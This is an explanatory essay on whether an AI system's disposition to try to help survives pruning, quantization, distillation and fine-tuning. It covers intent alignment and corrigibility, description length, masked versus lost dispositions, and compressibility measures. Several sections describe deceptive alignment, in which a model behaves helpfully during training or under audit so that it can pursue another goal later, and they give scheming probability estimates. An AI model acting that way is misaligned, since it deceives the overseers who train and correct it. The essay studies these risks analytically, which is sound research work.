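# Simplicity and robustness of a disposition: what the claim that "trying to help" survives compression requires

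## The claim that trying to help survives compression

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems try to do what people want. One argument in the field holds that the intention to help is simple, far simpler than the full detail of what people value, so an AI system that has this intention will keep it when engineers copy the system into a smaller one or otherwise alter it. The argument grew out of the work of alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It matters for any plan in which one generation of AI systems helps train the next, because an intention that weakens slightly with each copy may eventually disappear.

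The systems in question are neural networks, which compute outputs from inputs using a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs on the training examples. If the network has an intention to help, that intention is in the weights rather than in a line of code someone wrote, so any operation that changes the weights could change the intention.

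The argument conflates three properties: a short description, a network that engineers can shrink without much harm, and stability when somebody disturbs the network or trains it further. Something can have one without another. A four-digit door code is short but useless if one digit is wrong, while a long novel is still readable with hundreds of misprints.

### Trying and succeeding

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with a person H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He gave the same definition in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), under the narrower name of intent alignment. Aligned intent in this sense is the disposition to try to help the people the system works for, whether or not it succeeds. Competence is how well the system achieves what it tries to do.

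In Christiano's example, an assistant goes to buy apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants and was only mistaken about what that was. Knowing H better would make it more useful but not more aligned. An aligned assistant may also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. That last error matters for chains of AI systems because good intent in one generation does not guarantee good intent in the next.

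A smaller copy of a model usually knows less and reasons less well, so it will make more mistakes, such as buying the wrong fruit, though it may still be trying to help as much as the original. A copy could also keep every skill but stop trying to help. A single helpfulness score doesn't distinguish between these failures. To do that, an experimenter needs cases in which the system demonstrably knows what the person wants and can provide it.

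Christiano notes that asking whether an assistant is trying to help its operator, H, may have no meaning if the assistant is too limited to recognise or communicate with H, so a network compressed far enough may no longer offer a test of the claim. He also calls his definition "extremely imprecise", and warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are trying to maximise it.

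### Where the claim comes from

Christiano's plan for building powerful and helpful AI is called iterated distillation and amplification. It starts with a weak agent that people have reason to trust. In the amplification step, many copies of the agent work together, or run for longer, to achieve more than one copy could. In the distillation step, engineers train a single new agent on the group's work. The new agent then replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu compares each round to two steps forward and one step back, because the new agent should be stronger than its predecessor but much weaker than the group that trained it.

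Zhu grants that imitation alone would lose a lot of fine detail, and that a loss tolerable in one round looks worse after a hundred. The plan therefore adds other kinds of training. The group rewards the new agent for work the group approves of, questions it about its reasoning, and penalizes subversive answers. "Red teams" construct situations that would tempt an agent to misbehave. According to Zhu, most of the assurance about alignment comes from this further training, and he calls it a common misconception that the agenda consists only of copying.

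The other part of the background is corrigibility, a word that often refers to narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) uses it much more broadly, for the disposition to help people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. Christiano contrasts an agent that acts on what its overseer prefers now with one that has its own copy of the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. If that copy is slightly wrong, the second agent and its overseer become adversaries. The first agent has an easier task, because even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they do not want to be lied to and that they want a machine to turn off when they press the button. Christiano argues that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than devising a deceptive plan.

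The second agent also has a reason to repair its own errors, since it can predict that the overseer would want them repaired. Christiano concludes that corrigibility creates "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes", so many slightly wrong starting points still lead to good outcomes. In his view, engineers therefore do not have to get alignment exactly right at the start and then preserve it.

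This basin is broad in the space of preferences, whereas compression acts on weights. Rounding every weight slightly is a small change to the file, but Christiano gives no way to measure how far it moves the preferences. He accepts that some "small" changes in the space of possible minds would push an agent out of the basin, and he sets aside the question of whether the agent's learned predictor is reliable. He adds that if corrigibility has to be learned, it can also fail to be robust, so it cannot be the protection against such failures. Damage from compression could well be one of them.

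Zhu brings the pieces together. If a person delegates oversight to a well-meaning assistant, who delegates to another, the one a hundred layers down may have a badly distorted idea of what the person cares about. Zhu's remedy is to aim for corrigibility, which he describes as alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned. Question 1.3.2 of the FAQ then asks whether corrigibility could get distorted in the same way, and the answer reports two "strong intuitions" of Christiano's:

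- Corrigibility "has a simple core that should be easy for humans to impart" to powerful AI systems.
- Corrigibility is robust, in that agents which are somewhat corrigible want to become more so.

Zhu writes that on this view, human approval may be complex and hard to get right, but corrigibility is straightforward to learn and "most likely to improve over distillation rather than worsen". According to a note at the top of the FAQ, Christiano had no major disagreement with it and endorsed it as a reasonable representation of his views, though he might have put many small points differently.

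The first intuition, that corrigibility has a simple core, gives a reason to expect training to instil it, but not, by itself, to expect it to survive changes to the network. The prediction of improvement rests on the second intuition, where "robust" describes what an agent wants for its own future, not how much damage its weights can take.

Even the first intuition is weaker than it may seem. The idea of a "simple core" comes from the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would rely on one only if it were simple enough to formalise and check. Christiano takes it to mean that corrigible behaviour is easy to learn, and he does not expect a specification that is both simple and useful. Zhu also requires that the agent already be past some threshold of corrigibility, and that its overseers be reliable, because an agent that "goes insane" on a strange input does not stay corrigible. He reports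 that Christiano thought corrigibility might be impossible to learn safely or might not be robust, and would in either case be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda.

### Four meanings of "survives compression"

Zhu writes about distillation, which is one of several operations that people have in mind when they talk of compressing or altering a model. Four of them need a definition:

- *Pruning* sets some of a network's weights to zero.
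- *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits.
- *Distillation* trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher.
- *Fine-tuning* trains an already trained model further, on a smaller dataset.

The claim that trying to help survives compression changes its meaning with the operation, and so does the evidence that would count against it.

| What the intent has to survive | What the resulting model inherits | What would count against the claim |
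|---|---|---|
| Shrinking an existing network by pruning or quantization | The old weights, thinned out or rounded | The shrunken network can tell what the user wants, could provide it, and no longer tries |
| Transfer to a smaller student | Examples of the teacher's behaviour | The student matches the teacher on the training examples and pursues something else elsewhere |
| Later training | The old weights, moved towards a new goal | Training for an unrelated purpose removes the intent |
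| Many rounds | Whatever the previous round passed on | Small losses add up from round to round |

Fine-tuning pushes a model towards whatever the new data reward, whereas rounding errors aren't directed at any goal. A disposition that survives a lot of random noise might therefore still be lost after a short period of fine-tuning. In distillation, the student usually learns from the teacher's answers without receiving its weights, and several different dispositions may produce the same answers to the same questions.

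If each round independently had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the intent, the chance that it survived a hundred rounds would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Christiano expects corrigible systems to repair their own errors, which would prevent the losses from compounding in this way.

The FAQ's claim is about transferring a disposition over many rounds, and both the transfer and the repetition differ somewhat from ordinary compression. The student in Christiano's plan is smaller than the whole group of agents that trains it, but it is supposed to be more capable than the single agent it replaces, and Zhu accepts that its reasoning may be much more complex. It is also trained with rewards and audits, in addition to examples to imitate. An experiment showing that a network stays helpful after pruning would therefore support a different claim, and a failed distillation by imitation alone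 would not refute the FAQ's claim.

### Lost and masked dispositions

All four versions refer to a disposition, which is harder to observe than behaviour because it is what a system would do across a range of circumstances, including ones that have not occurred. A glass, for example, is fragile even while it stands safely on a shelf. Some philosophers understand desire in the same way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a dispositionalist view, on which to desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. Narrow versions of this view do not appeal to conscious experience, so one can ask whether a network is disposed to help without first settling whether it feels anything.

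The obvious test for a disposition is a conditional. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the counterexamples that have led most philosophers to look for something better. C. B. Martin published the first in 1994. He imagined a device called the electro-fink, which in one version makes a live wire dead the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is live, yet it would not conduct if touched. Philosophers call a disposition finkish when testing for it would remove it.

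David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) describes a sorcerer who likes a fragile glass and resolves to cast a spell the instant anyone strikes it, changing the glass so that it won't break. Until then the glass is an exact duplicate of the other glasses from its production line, and Lewis concludes that it is as fragile as they are. His revised analysis uses the causal basis of a disposition, the property inside the thing that would combine with the blow to cause the breaking. Roughly, a thing has the disposition if it has such a property and would give the response if it were struck and kept the property for long enough.

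When a glass wrapped in packing material is struck, the blow doesn't change its structure, and the glass survives because the packing absorbs the shock. Mark Johnston calls this masking. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, restates an argument he first published in 1998 and uses the term "antidotes", since a poison keeps its chemistry even when the person who swallows it has taken the remedy. Bird also describes an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting calming drug when first provoked, the drug temporarily removes his irascibility, which makes it finkish. If he bites his tongue instead, he is just as irascible but doesn't show it.

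In a network, the causal basis of trying to help is whatever in the weights produces the helping. An operation removes the disposition if it destroys this basis, and masks the disposition if it leaves the basis in place but adds something that blocks its effect. The weights of a deployed model ordinarily stay fixed while people talk to it, so a hostile prompt can mask a disposition that lies in the weights but cannot remove it. Pruning, quantization and fine-tuning all change the weights, and any of them could remove or mask the disposition.

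Something can also appear to have a disposition it lacks. In an example from Lewis, the Hater of Styrofoam tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish ends up broken, though it wasn't fragile in the ordinary way. Similarly, an AI system that helped only because an auditor might catch it if it didn't would behave correctly without having the disposition to help. If researchers tested the compressed system only under audit, they could wrongly conclude that compression had preserved a disposition that the original never had.

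One objection is that the mask may lie in the same weights as the disposition it masks. Handfield and Bird argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that an agent lacks a straightforward disposition, rather than having one that is masked, when some of the dispositions opposing it are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the agent. By that standard, a network whose fine-tuning has given it a lasting tendency to refuse is not disposed to help. Other philosophers, including Clarke and Ashwell, accept that a mask can be inside the object. Lewis allows that one thing can have two opposite dispositions at once, provided that one of them is finkish, and suspects that the dispute over masking may be a matter of "styles of book-keeping". His attitude seems sensible for experiments on networks, because one can investigate both what a network now does and what remains inside it, whichever is called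 the disposition.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial grammar whose hidden rules the researchers knew. They then fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only some of the rules. In one set-up, which kept three of every six rules, the share of deleted rules in the networks' output soon fell from about half to nearly zero. Yet when a deleted rule appeared in the input, the networks still treated it as equivalent to the surviving ones and predicted the next symbol well. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

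Suppression and real loss also respond differently to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The time to suppression scales with the inverse of the rate, and the time to real loss scales with the inverse of its square, so cutting the rate tenfold delays suppression about tenfold and real loss about a hundredfold. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in a transformer trained on bilingual text and then fine-tuned on one of the languages.

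A network can recover facts it seemed to have forgotten. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new ones that overlapped with only one of the old sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though the network never saw those biographies again, and then declined slowly and permanently. The collapse came from a shift of all the stored facts in one common direction, and subtracting that shift removed the collapse. The slow decline came from changes specific to each fact. A test at the low point would therefore have counted as lost many facts that the network still stored but couldn't recall.

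*Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that act as a mask. They arise when developers try to make a model unlearn something, and they suppress the display of the knowledge instead of removing it. A harmful disposition could likewise survive its apparent removal, so the distinction between loss and masking gives no special reassurance about helpfulness. All three works concern rules or knowledge, not motives. Luo and colleagues could look for a deleted rule inside the network because they had written the grammar themselves. An experimenter testing whether an intention to help is lost or masked has no such grammar to start from.

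## Description length: how few bits specify a disposition

Christiano's claim that corrigibility has a simple core needs a measure of simplicity. The most exact one comes from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can print "01" a million times, but printing the results of two million coin flips almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list of results.

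### Kolmogorov complexity

Mathematicians call this length the Kolmogorov complexity of the object, after Andrey Kolmogorov, who first published on it in 1963. For a string of symbols x and a programming language U, it is

K_U(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program in U that outputs x.

The value depends on the language. If a language had a built-in command for printing *Hamlet*, the play would have a complexity of only a few bits in that language. The invariance theorem limits how much this can matter. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

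|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This holds because putting an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of the shortest program for x in V gives a program in U that outputs x. The new program is longer by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. Swapping U and V gives the other half of the inequality.

An interpreter of 5,000 bits is negligible for a string with a complexity of a billion bits. But if two dispositions differ by only 30 bits in one language, their order could easily reverse in another. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether AI systems will behave well in training to gain power later. Some arguments that they will do so appeal to the simplicity of their goals. Carlsmith notes that people usually ignore the constant in such arguments, and that it isn't clear when this is justified.

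There is also no general method for computing K. If there were, a short program could use it to check all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a billion bits. That program would itself be a description of the string, and far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Writing down a short description of something proves that one exists, but there is no general way to prove that a description is the shortest. Any figure for the complexity of trying to help is at present a guess.

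To measure a disposition's description length, we can represent it as a program that takes a situation as input and outputs the system's response. Many programs would count as trying to help, because helpers can be brilliant or incompetent, and most of the difference in length between these programs would come from what the helpers know. The claim that helping is simple is only about how many bits the helping adds to a system that already has certain knowledge and skills.

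### Background knowledge

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y as input. Here y is the background knowledge. The chain rule connects the two kinds of complexity:

K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x|y),

up to a small error that grows only logarithmically. In words, describing x and y together costs as much as describing y and then adding whatever x still needs.

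"Do what Ana wants" is a short instruction for anyone who knows who Ana is and what it is to want something. A programmer starting from nothing would have to supply all of that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rough model of people, including Ana, takes 100,000 bits, and that the full detail of what she values takes another 5 million. The concept of a paperclip takes 3,000 bits, and turning any concept the system already has into a goal takes 200. The invented description lengths, in bits, are then:

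| What the system already knows | "Do what Ana wants" | A complete copy of Ana's values | "Make paperclips" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,200 | 5,100,200 | 3,200 |
| A rough model of people | 200 | 5,000,200 | 3,200 |
| A detailed model of the world, including Ana's values and paperclips | 200 | 200 | 200 |

For a system that knows nothing, describing the goal of helping Ana takes about 31 times as many bits as describing the goal of making paperclips. For a system with a rough model of people, it takes a sixteenth as many. With a detailed model of the world, all three goals take the same number of bits. Whether trying to help is simple therefore depends on what the system already knows.

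The same applies to the claim that helping is far simpler than human values. Christiano's argument that even a crude model of people is enough fits the middle row, where the gap in description length is enormous. A very capable system would probably be closer to the bottom row. Once it has learned Ana's values in detail to predict her, making those values its own goal could take about as few extra bits as making helping her its goal.

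The world can supply some of the information too. In the discussion below Zhu's FAQ, Christiano observes that an object can move with the wind without containing a definition of wind, and that its designer needs to know only enough about wind to make a sail. Similarly, a helpful system doesn't have to contain a list of Ana's wishes if it can ask her.

The figure of 200 bits holds only if the instruction picks out the right target. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives the example of a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. The rule is short and usually works, but it fails if a human raises the duckling. An AI system could similarly serve whatever a certain computer stores, or whatever the person in a certain chair says. These targets usually coincide with the right one, and excluding them takes more bits.

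Compression can also remove the background knowledge that makes helping short to describe. A network shrunk until it lost its model of people would no longer have that knowledge, though how small student networks fare in practice has to be tested.

### Short but hard to reach

A disposition can have a short description and still be an unlikely product of training. Reachability is how likely a given training process is to produce a given disposition. One mathematical link between the two is the Levin bound. If someone draws a network's weights at random from a fixed distribution, the probability p(f) that the network computes a function f satisfies

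p(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c does not depend on f. Because this is only an upper limit, it implies that functions with long descriptions are rare, but it doesn't imply that functions with short descriptions are common. Carlsmith suspects that the result is nearly empty, since it seems to hold for any distribution over the weights. He finds more substance in experiments reported by Mingard, in which random weights did produce simpler functions more often, by a practical measure of simplicity.

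Training also tends to produce certain rules over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger describes a network that learns to sort shapes into two classes, one all blue and the other all red. It could learn to sort by colour or by shape, but swapping the colours shows that it learned colour every time. Both rules are short, so knowing that a rule has a short description would not have predicted which one the network learned.

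Hubinger also distinguishes training that reaches the same solution whatever happens early on from training whose result depends on the route it takes. He leans slightly towards the former but takes both seriously, because researchers who fine-tuned the language model BERT several times on the same data got versions that generalised very differently. If the route matters, training may never come near a particular solution, even a short one.

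Yudkowsky made a version of this objection in a comment on the FAQ. He grants that corrigibility probably has a core of lower algorithmic complexity than all of human value. But he expects training on human-labelled examples to miss that core, because deference is "an unusually anti-natural shape for cognition".

Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, that believes 51 is prime, though 51 is 3 times 17. The mind acts on this belief even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. It never comes to favour the hypothesis that 51 isn't prime, and never learns to work around the error. In every other respect it reasons well and can keep improving itself. Yudkowsky thinks such a mind has a relatively simple core.

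The false belief that 51 is prime takes only a few words to state, but it conflicts with much of what a capable mind would know. For instance, 51 chairs fit into three rows of seventeen, and ordinary division gives the factors. The mind would have to stop all of this from correcting the belief. People might try to train such a mind by labelling a large set of answers with what they thought would follow if 51 were prime. Yudkowsky considers this very unlikely to work, partly because he has a low opinion of gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error.

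He describes the precise core as stable, a fixed point that persists as the mind grows more capable and reflects on itself. His objection is that he thinks training would produce something else that gives similar answers. With deference, he expects the resemblance to break down as the system gets smarter, because almost any detailed way of thinking leads away from deference once a mind follows it through. He also expects trained systems to have "squiggles", odd departures from the intended behaviour on unusual inputs, like the mistakes image classifiers make on images slightly altered to fool them.

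In his replies, Christiano separates different questions about whether corrigibility is "simple". One is how easy it is to learn. He would measure this by how much bigger a model has to be to behave corrigibly on all inputs as well as do its task well. This is close to a conditional description length, with network size in place of program length. Another is whether a model trained to be corrigible in one situation will still be corrigible in a new one. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was mostly talking about this second question, and wrote that he himself did not care about it. He later called that wording much too strong, and explained that his plan does not rely on this kind of generalisation.

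He plans to look for inputs on which the model would fail catastrophically and to train on those too. He also wants an easier target than an exact copy of the behaviour people have in mind. The model should never choose actions that are well suited to breaking the training process, and it can keep a wide safety margin around them. He asks how much larger the model must be to do this, and whether training can find such a model.

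Christiano guessed that the smallest network that classifies all altered images correctly is bigger than the smallest network that gets most of them right. If the same is true of helpfulness, reliable helpfulness has a longer description than helpfulness that usually works, and pressure towards short descriptions would favour the less reliable version.

### Rivals that may be just as short

Helping's short description makes it more likely than the alternatives that do equally well in training only if those alternatives take more bits to describe. An obvious alternative is "do what earns Ana's approval". Like "do what Ana wants", it turns a single concept into a goal, and for a system that understands both concepts, the two goals may take about the same number of bits to specify. They lead to different actions when the system can get Ana's approval by fooling her.

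"Help Ana while she is watching" looks longer, since it adds a condition and the system needs another goal for the rest of the time. Hubinger argues that the weights don't have to contain the condition. Suppose a system's goal is to get as many gold coins as possible over the long term, and it understands that its developers are training it and will change it if it behaves badly. It can work out that it should help for now and collect coins later. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment. The system reasons this out each time it runs, so the weights only have to specify the goal of getting coins and the general ability to plan.

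His simplicity argument treats an AI system as having a model of the world, a procedure for making plans, and an objective. In demanding enough training, every successful system needs much the same world model and planning procedure, so he attributes the differences in length to the objective. He then compares the shortest objective in each of three classes:

- An *internally aligned* system has its own copy of what people want, and pays for the full length of that copy.
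- A *corrigibly aligned* system wants to find out what people want and then do it. It pays for a pointer that is accurate in every training situation.
- A *deceptively aligned* system can have any long-term objective at all, so it pays only for the shortest.

Hubinger argues that the objectives of aligned systems get longer as what people want gets more complicated, while a deceptive system's objective stays the same length. Christiano's own reasoning then counts against him, because an objective that points to what people want may well be shorter than one that copies it, but an unrelated objective could be shorter still.

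I would be a mistake to conclude that the gap must be large.

 

A helper could also do much of its work at run time. If a deceptive system can find out from its world model what its developers want, a helpful one can use the same knowledge, and the only extra bits it needs are those for the pointer. To estimate how many that is, Carlsmith supposes that a network has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so an efficient pointer to an average concept takes at most about 50 bits. If each bit takes up one weight, choosing the shortest possible goal saves at most 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion weights.

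Whether 50 bits is small depends on how strongly training favors shorter descriptions. It is a trivial share of the network's capacity. But if each extra bit halved the probability that training picked a system, a 50-bit advantage would make the shorter goal about a million billion times as likely. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way. Hubinger says nobody knows how many bits separate the deceptive system from the aligned one. He thinks a gap of 10 bits might be easy to close, whereas 10,000 could require a fundamental change in how developers train AI.

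If description length dominated, training should also produce some strange goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a system trained only to collect gold coins. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the shortest long-term goal, the system should end up wanting hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. He doubts this would happen, and the same doubt applies equally to any confident prediction that training will produce helpfulness because its description is short.

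Deceptive systems are slower, since they have to keep working out why they should behave well. Hubinger expects this to matter little, because developers want models that generalise, and networks just large enough to fit their training data tend to generalise badly. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. He still puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for capable, goal-directed systems trained by standard methods, mainly for reasons other than simplicity.

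Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the simplicity argument. They point out that if "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short codes to likely outcomes, then "simple" is just another word for "likely", and nobody can use it as independent evidence about what training will produce. Likewise, someone who calls helpfulness simple because networks seem to learn it easily can't then use its simplicity to explain why they learn it easily.

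Belrose and Pope also offer a parody of the simplicity argument. A network that has merely memorised its training data can do something very simple everywhere else, such as always giving the same answer. By the argument's logic, networks should memorise and fail on new cases, yet they usually generalise. The parody works against a loose use of "simple" but not against description length. In one experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. Listing those problems with their answers takes roughly 40,000 bits, and a routine for addition takes far fewer, so the shorter description generalises. In a reply to the essay, Steven Byrnes similarly argued that neither simplicity nor a proper count of the possibilities predicts that networks will fail to generalise.

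Belrose and Pope have another objection that is harder to answer. They doubt that networks have a separate place for a goal, where training could change the goal and leave the rest alone. They think a network learns many habits suited to different contexts, and that people describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. If they are right, there may be no 200-bit entry for "do what Ana wants" to compare in length with a rival goal. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, far below Carlsmith's 25 per cent. An estimate that low is hard to justify from the weakness of the opposing arguments alone.

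*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to not specifying how the choice is made. Its example is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is one third if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, one half if one picks its midpoint along a radius, and one quarter if one picks its midpoint from anywhere in the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure. For an AI system the procedure is training, and the length of a goal's description is at most one influence on what training produces.

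### The same description in different weights

Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the function a network computes, and many different networks can compute the same function. So even if helping had the shortest description of any disposition and training reliably produced it, we could not infer from this whether it would survive a change to the weights.

Two networks can compute the same function, with the same description length, but differ in how much a small change to a weight affects their output. For example, one network might multiply its input by a single weight of 1, while another multiplies it by 1,000 and then by 0.001. Both return their input unchanged. Adding 0.001 to the first network's weight changes its output by 0.1 per cent, but adding 0.001 to the second network's smaller weight doubles its output.

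Description length also barely changes when information is stored more than once, which is the usual protection against damage. If an engineer keeps three copies of a file and goes by the majority wherever they disagree, an error in one copy does no harm. But the three copies together have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity as one, because the shortest program for the file needs only a brief extra instruction to repeat the output.

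Yudkowsky expects his simple core to survive reflection, not the rounding or deletion of weights, so it doesn't fill this gap. Predicting the effect of such damage requires a measure that depends on the trained network itself, such as a code length based on the volume of nearby weight settings that work almost as well.

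## Compressibility: how far a trained network can be shrunk

Compressibility is how far engineers can shrink a particular trained network before a stated measure worsens by a stated amount. It is a property of the network, not of its disposition, because two networks that behave identically can differ greatly in compressibility.

The two networks described earlier both return their input unchanged, one with a single weight of 1 and the other with weights of 1,000 and 0.001. Suppose an engineer quantizes both by rounding every weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid, and accepts a squared error of up to 2^−10, about 0.001, when the input is 1. This allows the output to be off by about 3 per cent. For the first network, a grid from −1 to 1 with 32 intervals is fine enough, which takes 5 bits. The second network's grid has to reach 1,000 and still place 0.001 to within 3 per cent,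 which takes 32 million intervals, or 25 bits per weight. Giving each weight its own grid would remove most of this difference, so compressibility also depends on the method of compression.

### How much room the weights have

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, taken over many tokens. Other weight settings near the ones training found have nearly the same loss, and the more of them there are, the more coarsely an engineer can store the weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) make this relationship precise in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many different weight settings compute the same function.

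Imagine a network with only two weights, each between −1 and 1, that works best when both are zero. The tolerance ε is the extra loss the engineer accepts, here 1/10,000. The share of settings within the tolerance depends on how the loss rises away from the best setting:

| Extra loss | Share of settings within the tolerance | Bits needed to single out that region | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | about 1 in 12,700 | 13.6 | 1 |
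| w₁² (the second weight has no effect) | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ (the second weight has no effect) | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 1/4 |

The last column is the local learning coefficient, λ, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a measure of complexity for neural networks. It measures how fast the region shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. If the engineer tightens the tolerance a hundredfold, the region becomes 100 times smaller in the first row, 10 times smaller in the second and about 3 times smaller in the third. In general, for small ε, the volume of the region is

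V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that makes a small correction. In each row of the table, the number of bits is close to λ log₂(1/ε).

If all d weights of a network matter independently, λ is d/2. In real networks many changes to the weights cancel out or have no effect, which makes λ smaller.

Urdshals and colleagues connect λ to description length through a two-part code. A sender wants to transmit n pieces of data to a receiver who has the same network architecture but not the trained weights. The sender first transmits a setting of the weights, and then the data in a code based on that network's predictions, in which a piece of data with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. More precise weights lengthen the first part and shorten the second. The best compromise is a tolerance proportional to 1/n, because n pieces of data cannot justify finer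 distinctions. Singling out a region of volume V costs log(1/V), so putting 1/n in place of ε gives

excess length = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded.

The excess is measured against a code based on the true distribution of the data. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces this distribution exactly. The code being compared gives short descriptions to functions that occupy a large volume of weight settings, so what counts as simple depends on the architecture, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language.

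The next step is from the theorem to an actual grid. A grid with spacing h divides the space of weights into cells of volume h^d. Rounding is safe if the whole cell around the trained weights lies inside the region of tolerable loss. Urdshals and colleagues replace this with a weaker condition, that the cell's volume is no larger than the region's. Setting the two volumes equal gives the number of bits per weight, to leading order:

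b = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

For a network with a million weights and a tolerance of 2^−10, log₂(1/ε) is 10. If λ is 100,000, the formula gives 0.1 × 10 = 1 bit per weight, and if λ is 200,000, it gives 2 bits. The second network would compress to a file twice as large as the first, although both could have the same loss and give the same answers.

Urdshals and colleagues describe this step as "less formal" than the theorem, and it can fail badly. In the second row of the table, the region is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square cell with the same area has sides of 0.2, so it extends far beyond the strip's width. The formula also leaves out the constant c. The two networks at the start of this section both have a λ of 1/2. The formula correctly gives 5 bits for the one-weight network, but for the other it gives 2.5 bits per weight, when a common grid needs 25. λ describes what an ideal code could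 achieve, and a plain grid may need many more bits.

### Different programs for the same function

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, study how a program's inner workings affect this geometry. They use Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any other by reading that machine's table from a tape. Murfet and Troiani let the universal machine misread each entry with some probability, which turns the separate programs into points in a continuous space. They can then change a program slightly and see how much worse its output becomes.

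One of their programs decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They run it for two steps on six short strings and list 30 ways the universal machine could misread an entry. For 24 of the 30, a single misreading never changes the answer, though two misreadings together can. Along those 24 directions λ is at most 6, compared with 12 if each direction mattered independently.

More generally, Murfet and Troiani show that when a program corrects errors as it runs, the upper bound on λ is lower. They conclude that two algorithms with the same predictions can have different local geometry. Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over weight settings according to how well they fit the data, can then favour one algorithm over the other. The evidence is mathematical and concerns tiny programs. When they compare two versions of the A-detecting machine along one direction, the geometry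 is the same, so a difference in the program doesn't always change the geometry.

Even if we measured one helpful network's λ perfectly, we therefore could not infer another's from it. Training might produce a helpful network that stores its behaviour compactly, or one that needs nearly every weight to be right.

### Measurements on language models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. A program starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps, each combining random noise, a push towards lower loss and a pull back to the starting point. It then subtracts the starting loss from the average loss over these steps and multiplies the difference by a known factor. If many nearby weight settings have nearly the same loss as the trained weights, the difference is small and so is the estimate of λ.

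Urdshals and colleagues compared such estimates with compressibility in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. The models they tested had between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each snapshot, the researchers rounded the weights to an evenly spaced grid, cutting off extreme values at whatever point gave the lowest loss. They made the grid coarser until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), then recorded the number of intervals. With that rise, the probability of the right token typically falls to about 61 per cent of what it was.

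Snapshots with a higher estimated λ needed finer grids. Over much of training the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of about 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). The fits leave out some snapshots. They also relate λ to the number of grid intervals, whereas the formula makes the number of bits proportional to λ, but these two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

A more serious difficulty is that λ and the number of intervals both rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues found that their curves look much alike when plotted against the training step. Two quantities that grow together over time will correlate even if neither depends on the other. The theory gives a reason to expect a real connection, but comparing networks with the same amount of training and different λ would test it better.

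The appendices extend the comparison to other ways of altering a network:

- Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly did more harm to snapshots with a higher λ. In the largest model the effect levelled off late in training.
- Noise proportional to each weight gave a similar result, in that snapshots with a higher λ mostly tolerated less of it. When every weight received noise of the same size the picture was mixed, probably because the weights themselves change in size during training.
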